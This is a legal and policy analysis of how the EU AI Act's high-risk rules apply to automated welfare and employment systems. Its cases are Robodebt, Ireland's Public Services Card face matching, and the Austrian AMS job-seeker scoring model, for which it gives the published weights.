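Under a very broad definition of AI, a benefits office might have to put a spreadsheet that adds up housing costs through all the high-risk procedures. Many of those procedures address problems that fixed rules mostly don't have. A machine-learning model can pick up a bias that nobody put into it, and its developers may be unable to explain why it refused a particular person. By contrast, a lawyer can find the fault in the Universal Credit regulations by reading them.

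A bad rule can also do harm when officials apply it by hand. In the Johnson case, Lord Justice Underhill accepted that a workable benefits system may need simple rules that ignore some differences between people, and added that this would be true of a system run on paper. If the rule is at fault, there is a good argument for correcting it instead of regulating the computer that applies it.

Robodebt is the best answer to this argument. Staff had used averages before, but automation let the government drop much of the individual checking and send debt notices in huge numbers. The formula was simple, but that did little to help people who could no longer find the payslips to disprove the result. The final Act's definition also gives agencies a reason to choose fixed rules over a learning system if they want to avoid the high-risk requirements. That choice may be an improvement where the fixed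 rules are public and sensible, but Robodebt's rule was unlawful from the start.

The narrower definition is reasonable for a law about AI, but a law about automated decisions could cover systems that it leaves out. The Royal Commission recommended that Australia consider a common legal framework for automation in government services, whatever the technique. Under this framework, people would have a clear way to seek review, departments would explain their automated decisions in plain language, and independent experts could examine the rules and algorithms. These measures would suit the French housing calculator and a machine-learning model equally well.

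### What other law protects claimants

Data protection law still covers claimants in the EU, whether or not a program is AI. The GDPR requires agencies to keep personal data accurate and lets people see the data held about them. It also limits automated decisions, though national law can authorise them if it provides safeguards. When processing is likely to create a high risk for people's rights, the organisation responsible must first assess that risk.

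Administrative law allows courts to strike down a decision that has no legal basis or that no reasonable authority could have made. The claimants in Johnson won this way, and the Australian government conceded in court in 2019 that a debt it had raised by averaging was unlawful. Both victories came late. Johnson and Woods went to court in April 2018, and the government changed the rules two years and seven months later. Another of the four claimants, Erin Barrett, said she fell about £1,800 behind with her rent in the first nine months of her claim. Rules for high-risk systems could in principle prevent such harm by making an agency examine a system before launching it.

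### The Irish services card

Face-matching software learns from examples, so Ireland's identity checks almost certainly involve AI. It is harder to tell whether the Act treats them as high-risk.

People who apply for welfare in Ireland generally need a Public Services Card. To get one, they bring proof of identity and address to an appointment, where staff photograph them. Software turns the photograph into a template, a set of facial measurements, and compares it with those of past applicants to catch people who have already registered, perhaps under another name.

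The department responsible suspended payments to hundreds of people who had not registered, and said that the "vast majority" of them were no longer in the country. Human Rights Watch found exceptions, including a woman in her seventies who went without about €13,000 in pension payments over 18 months because she refused to register for a card she did not think was mandatory. In 2019 the department denied benefits to a teacher who had broken her ankle and could not travel to the welfare office. Neither woman lost money through a false match, so more accurate software would not have helped them.

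False matches are still a serious concern. The department had published no accuracy rates, and a 2019 study by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that facial identification was less accurate for darker-skinned women than for white men. Searching a larger database also produces more false matches. According to *Assessment of PSC facial recognition software* (2023), a critique by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, the department held photographs and templates of 3.2 million cardholders. Suppose, hypothetically, that the software wrongly matches two different faces once in a million comparisons. A check against one stored photograph would almost never produce a false match, but a search through 3.2 million would produce about three per applicant.

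Ireland's data protection authority ruled against the department on 12 June 2025, after an inquiry of almost four years. It found that the department had not identified a valid legal basis for collecting the face data, had therefore kept the data unlawfully, had not told people enough about the process, and had left required details out of its advance risk assessment. The Data Protection Commission's *DPC announces conclusion of investigation into use of facial matching technology* (2025) reports fines of €550,000 and an order to stop processing the data within nine months unless the department could find a valid legal basis. The authority did not object to the registration scheme in principle. According to its summary of the decision, *Inquiry concerning the Department of Social Protection*, it also found no evidence of poor security.

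The department asked the High Court the following month to overturn the decision, as Irish Legal News reported in *Department of Social Protection to fight GDPR ruling in court*. The case was still pending in spring 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Ireland wants to make its welfare card more like a national ID*. The government has meanwhile moved to let holders add their date of birth to the card and use it voluntarily as official identification, which opposition politicians say will create a national identity card in all but name, according to The Irish Times' *Changes to Public Services Card will create 'de facto' national ID card* (2026).

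### The exception for identity verification

Human Rights Watch thought the draft Act would class the Irish check as high-risk. This was already a broad reading, because the draft's biometrics entry covered identification "at a distance", and Irish applicants sit for a photograph in an office. Annex III of the final Act covers "remote biometric identification" and explicitly excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that a person is who they claim to be.

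The exception does not fit the Irish search well. The final Act defines verification as a one-to-one comparison, such as checking an applicant's face against the photograph in her own passport. The Irish software compares one face with many other people's to find out whether the applicant is also registered under another identity. This is identification, which carries a greater risk of false matches.

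The entry on biometrics probably still does not cover the search. The final Act defines a remote system as one that identifies people "without their active involvement, typically at a distance". An applicant who attends an appointment and poses for a photograph is actively involved, even if she has no real choice. The Irish check therefore seems to be neither verification nor remote identification under the Act's definitions.

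The Irish check might also count as high-risk under the entry on public benefits. Someone without a card cannot get welfare payments, so a match that blocks registration can also block a benefit. But the department could reply that the software looks for duplicate registrations and does not evaluate eligibility, which is what the entry covers. *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives examples of systems that should and should not count as high-risk. The benefits entry would be the better basis for bringing the Irish check under the high-risk rules, because classification would depend on how a match affects a claimant's payments rather than on her distance from the camera.

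## Job-seeker profiling in Austria and Poland, and the duties of agencies

The entry on public benefits in Annex III may also cover non-financial help, such as the training places, apprenticeships and advice that employment services provide. The Austrian and Polish services developed software to steer this help towards some job seekers and away from others.

### How the Austrian model scored people

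In *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell* (2018), Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter described the model they had built for the AMS, Austria's public employment service. It predicted a job seeker's chance of finding work from gender, age group, citizenship, education, health, care duties, occupation, work history and the local job market. It used logistic regression, which gives each characteristic a weight, adds up the weights and converts the total into a probability.

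The AMS then sorted people into three groups. The high group had more than a 66 percent chance of at least 90 days of unsubsidised work within seven months. The low group had less than a 25 percent chance of at least 180 days of work within two years. Everyone else went into the middle group, which was to get most of the support. *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (Allhutter, Cech and colleagues, 2020) reported that the AMS chose this approach because it believed expensive programmes did little for the hiring chances of the other two groups. The AMS planned to pass the low group on to an outside institution.

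The developers published the weights for one short-term version of the model. Its baseline is a man under 30 with Austrian citizenship, only compulsory schooling, a service job and steady recent employment, who lives in a district with a good job market. His total is 0.10, which converts to 52 percent. The other rows apply the same weights to people who differ from him only as described.

| Person | Weights added | Predicted chance |
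|---|---|---|
| Man in the starting group | None | 52% |
| Woman | −0.14 | 49% |
| Woman with care duties | −0.14, −0.15 | 45% |
| Man with a health impairment | −0.67 | 36% |
| Man aged 50 or over | −0.70 | 35% |
| Woman with care duties and a health impairment | −0.14, −0.15, −0.67 | 30% |

A man with children still gets 52 percent, because the weight for care duties applies only to women. The AMS justified this by saying that care duties had hardly any effect on men's prospects in its data. Where people live can matter as much as their health. Living in one of the two worst types of district lowers a job seeker's score by 0.82 or 0.83.

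A lower score does not always mean less help. If the man in the starting group has registered as unemployed once before, briefly, in the past four years, the model adds 0.65, which brings him to 68 percent and into the high group. A woman with the same record reaches 65 percent, so she stays in the middle group and keeps her access to full support. Near the 25 percent line, a similar deduction could hurt her by pushing her into the low group.

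*Austria's employment agency rolls out discriminatory algorithm, sees no problem* (Kayser-Bril, 2019) reports that Johannes Kopf, a member of the AMS board, replied to critics that women were underrepresented in the low group and that the AMS was committed to spending half of its resources on women. Catherine Barnard, a specialist in discrimination law at Cambridge, thought that the weighting probably still broke EU equality law and that the caseworkers' discretion "would be no defense". Average figures for women also do not help an individual woman who loses a course because of her sex. The spending commitment was not a secure safeguard either, because a policy of equal funding for men and women had recently ended, as Allhutter and colleagues noted.

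### Whether the sorting made sense

The developers reported that 80 to 84 percent of their predictions for the high group were correct, and 81 to 91 percent for the low group. In *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues (2025) got much worse results when they rebuilt the version for young adults from published weights and tested it on data from 678 job seekers in Vienna. It misclassified about a third of them, and only half of the people it placed in the high group found enough work. Being female raises the score in this version, so the model wrongly placed women in the high group more often than it did men.

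This test is better evidence about the model than about the harm it would have done, because the job seekers were all under 25 and the AMS had said it would give this age group full support whatever their score. The rebuilt model was also a simplified version of the AMS's procedure.

A more basic problem is that the score estimates who will find a job, while an employment service needs to know who will gain from a course. Better predictions would not fix this. If a course raises one person's chance of work from 15 to 25 percent and another's from 45 to 55 percent, it helps both equally, even though the second person is far more likely to end up in work. *Algorithmic Profiling*, an economic evaluation published by the Austrian research institute WIFO, found no systematic evidence that programmes work less well for people with low predicted prospects than for those with medium ones. Moving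 support from the low group to the middle group, as the AMS proposed, did not bring the expected gains in efficiency.

This supports Human Rights Watch's argument about purpose better than the weights do, because even a model with no gender effects would have denied courses to people they might help.

### The court case and the Polish tool

Austria's data protection authority stopped the project in August 2020, before its nationwide launch. It found no sufficient legal basis for the project and thought the scores amounted to prohibited automated decisions. Human Rights Watch still described the algorithm in the present tense in November 2021.

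The Federal Administrative Court sided with the AMS in December 2020, and the authority appealed. Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), sent the case back in December 2023. On 1 September 2025 the lower court again ruled for the AMS. According to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025), the court held that the tool was lawful because advisers kept full authority over the decision and could override the score. The news site PPC Land reported that the court also found that advisers had received comprehensive training and always interviewed the job seeker first. The authority could still file an extraordinary appeal after the ruling.

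The AMS won its case too late to save the tool. According to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*, it had to delete the system and its data in autumn 2020, losing almost all of a project worth about €2.5 million. Kopf said that the AMS would not revive it.

Poland had used a similar tool for several years. According to Human Rights Watch, the labour ministry introduced it in May 2014 and divided job seekers into those with suitable qualifications, those who needed support and those "distant from the labor market". People in the last category, who were disproportionately women, older people, disabled people and people with little schooling, had almost no access to training or apprenticeships. The Constitutional Tribunal objected that the government had profiled people without the legislature's approval. Human Rights Watch dates both the ruling and the end of the tool to 2019.

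Polish practice also casts doubt on the safeguard that satisfied the Austrian court, the adviser's right to override the score. Allhutter and colleagues cite a 2015 study which found that Polish caseworkers hardly ever changed the category the system suggested. Advisers may lack the time or the confidence to override it.

### Whether job-seeker scoring is high-risk

Point 5(a) of Annex III, the entry on public benefits, covers essential public assistance services as well as payments. According to a recital, these services include social services that protect people who have lost their jobs. The Austrian model learned its weights from past cases, so it would probably count as AI, although Kopf contrasted its "regression calculations" with AI.

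If a low score closes off courses that other job seekers can get, an employment service could only weakly object that the score sets priorities and does not decide eligibility. If a court decided that the courses were not "essential", point 3(a) might apply instead, because it covers AI that determines access to vocational training institutions.

It is less clear whether point 5(a) covers fraud scores, but the better reading is that it does. Point 5(b), on credit scoring, expressly excludes systems that detect financial fraud, while point 5(a) has no such exception, which suggests that lawmakers did not mean to exempt tools that look for benefit fraud. An agency could still argue that a score used only to select people for a check does not evaluate their eligibility, but the purpose of the check is to find benefits to cut or reclaim.

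The European Commission published draft guidelines on these questions for consultation on 19 May 2026. Under the draft, a system's intended purpose determines its classification, and human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk". The human involvement that kept the Austrian tool lawful under data protection law would therefore not take it out of Annex III.

Human involvement can matter for an exemption, however. Under Article 6(3), a system on the Annex III list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm and meets at least one of four conditions:

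- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

The exemption is never available to a system that profiles people, which means using automated processing of personal data to evaluate things like their health, economic situation or performance at work. The Austrian model did this, and so does any fraud score built from a claimant's records. Without this limit, the AMS could have argued that its score was exempt because it only prepared the adviser's assessment, and agencies could take most of their scoring tools out of the high-risk rules by having an official sign off on each result.

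A provider could not gain an exemption by splitting up a system either, because the Commission would treat parts that together influence a decision as a single system. A program that sorts scanned payslips into folders could remain exempt, but only if it is separate from the scoring and does not supply data to it.

### Human Rights Watch's demands and the final Act

The table compares eight of the organisation's demands for high-risk systems and future bans with the final Act.

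| Demand | Result | What the final Act provides |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessments by agencies | Partly met | Article 27 requires one before first use, but only a summary becomes public |
| Registration of public use | Partly met | Article 49 makes public agencies register the systems they use, but not the dates of use |
| Published source code | Not met | No duty to publish it |
| Trained staff who are free to override | Partly met | Articles 14 and 26 require training and authority, but do not protect staff who override from reprisals |
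| Complaint, explanation and appeal | Partly met | Article 85 allows complaints to a national authority and Article 86 gives a right to an explanation, but there is no new right of appeal |
| Independent inspection instead of self-certification | Partly met | Article 43 keeps self-assessment for benefits systems, while Article 77 gives bodies that protect fundamental rights access to documents |
| Fines | Partly met | Article 99 sets fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of a company's turnover for many breaches, but each state decides how far it will fine public bodies |
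| A way to add new bans | Partly met | Article 112 requires a yearly review by the Commission, but a new ban needs new legislation |

Lawmakers have already added to the bans once, though not through the procedure with public participation that Human Rights Watch wanted. The Digital Omnibus prohibits AI that produces child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

The Austrian case suggests that a model's weights may be more useful to publish than its source code. In 2019 the campaign group epicenter.works asked for the code, and AMS (2019) began its answer by naming open-source programs the developers used, such as the database PostgreSQL. The published weights showed how the model treats a woman of 50, which a database program cannot show, and they made both the public criticism and the later testing possible. But the AMS had released only two of its 96 models,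 according to Kayser-Bril. A duty to publish the weights and error rates of every model would have served job seekers better.

### What an impact assessment would have changed

Article 27 of the final Act goes furthest toward meeting Human Rights Watch's demands. It requires an agency to describe how it will use an AI system, which groups the system is likely to affect, what harm they could suffer, how staff will oversee the system and what the agency will do if something goes wrong. The agency must then notify the national supervisory authority of the results of this assessment.

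Article 27 would have required the AMS to name women with care duties and people with health impairments as groups at risk, and to say what it would do for them. The AMS would not have had to assess whether the system achieved its aim or whether it reduced support overall, which was the question Human Rights Watch cared about most. It could therefore have filed a complete assessment that still rested on the mistaken belief that courses are wasted on job-seekers in the low group.

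Timing also weakens the duty. Human Rights Watch wanted an assessment before an agency bought a system, but Article 27 requires it only before first use. An agency that has already paid for its software has a strong reason to conclude that the risks are manageable. Article 27 is also not among the provisions whose breach carries the €15 million fine, so any penalty for skipping the assessment is left to national law.

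The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the official text of the Digital Omnibus, now allows agencies that deploy high-risk systems to process sensitive personal data where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. Previously only providers had this permission. An agency could use it to check whether a score works worse for disabled people, although the permission does not require it to do so.

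### Staff who disagree with the score

Article 14 of the final Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can disregard or reverse the output. Article 26 requires agencies to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This requirement goes well beyond the draft Act, but the final text leaves out a protection that Human Rights Watch had noticed in an earlier, leaked version, which allowed staff to decline to use a system "without any reason to fear negative consequences". The final Act extends the EU's whistleblower rules to people who report breaches, but an adviser who thinks a score is wrong has not necessarily found a breach.

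Advisers' formal power to depart from the score may not be enough. In its plans, the AMS expected them to explain the score to each job seeker and to give reasons when they departed from it, but it also meant the system to make counselling faster. A busy adviser could save time by agreeing with the software.

Job seekers would not always benefit if advisers overrode the software more often. The AMS told Austria's ombudsman that advisers' estimates tended to be more pessimistic than the software's. If that is right, some people would do better with the software's score than with the adviser's estimate. To find out whether overrides help, agencies would need to record how often staff make them, in which direction, and whether the adviser or the software was right.

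The Omnibus also relaxed a general training duty. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they have to take measures to support that understanding. Article 26's specific requirement for the people who oversee high-risk systems is more important here.

### Stricter national rules

Human Rights Watch warned that the draft Act would generally prevent member states from adding stronger protections. The final Act still bars states from restricting the development, sale or use of AI systems on matters it regulates, unless the Act allows them to. For example, Article 2(11) lets states keep or adopt laws that better protect workers when employers use AI.

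Job seekers do not benefit from this exception, because the employment service is not their employer, though its advisers might. A state could pass a law that protects advisers from punishment for overriding a score, but it would not have the same freedom to strengthen protections for the unemployed people they advise.

It is reasonable to want uniform rules so that companies don't have to redesign the same software for each country, but this argument is much weaker when applied to a government's control over its own agencies. A state can decline to buy profiling software, and it can require a specific statute before an agency profiles anyone, as the Polish tribunal did. States therefore probably keep more freedom to set their own rules than Human Rights Watch feared, especially when they regulate how officials make decisions rather than what providers may sell.

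### The delay to 2027 and 2030

The high-risk duties for the uses in Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027. Systems already in service by then come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, except that systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If the French family benefits fund's new scoring model is high-risk, the fund could run it unchanged until August 2030 without meeting these duties.

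The European Union said it was changing the rules mainly because of delays in Technical standards that tell providers how to comply and in setting up the national bodies meant to supervise them, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. Both delays matter because a provider that has to prove its system is accurate enough needs to know what counts as proof, and a claimant's right to complain is of little use if no authority is ready to receive the complaint.

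But these reasons justify delaying the provider's duties much better than the agency's. An employment service does not need a European technical standard to list the people its software might harm, or to train its advisers. The delay also rewards governments for being slow, since the states that were late in setting up supervisors also run many of the agencies that now have more time. It also encourages those agencies to rush, because one that launches a system just before 2 December 2027 and leaves its design unchanged gets up to 32 months longer to comply than one that launches just after. Lawmakers could have kept the original date for impact assessments and staff training while giving providers longer to meet the technical requirements.
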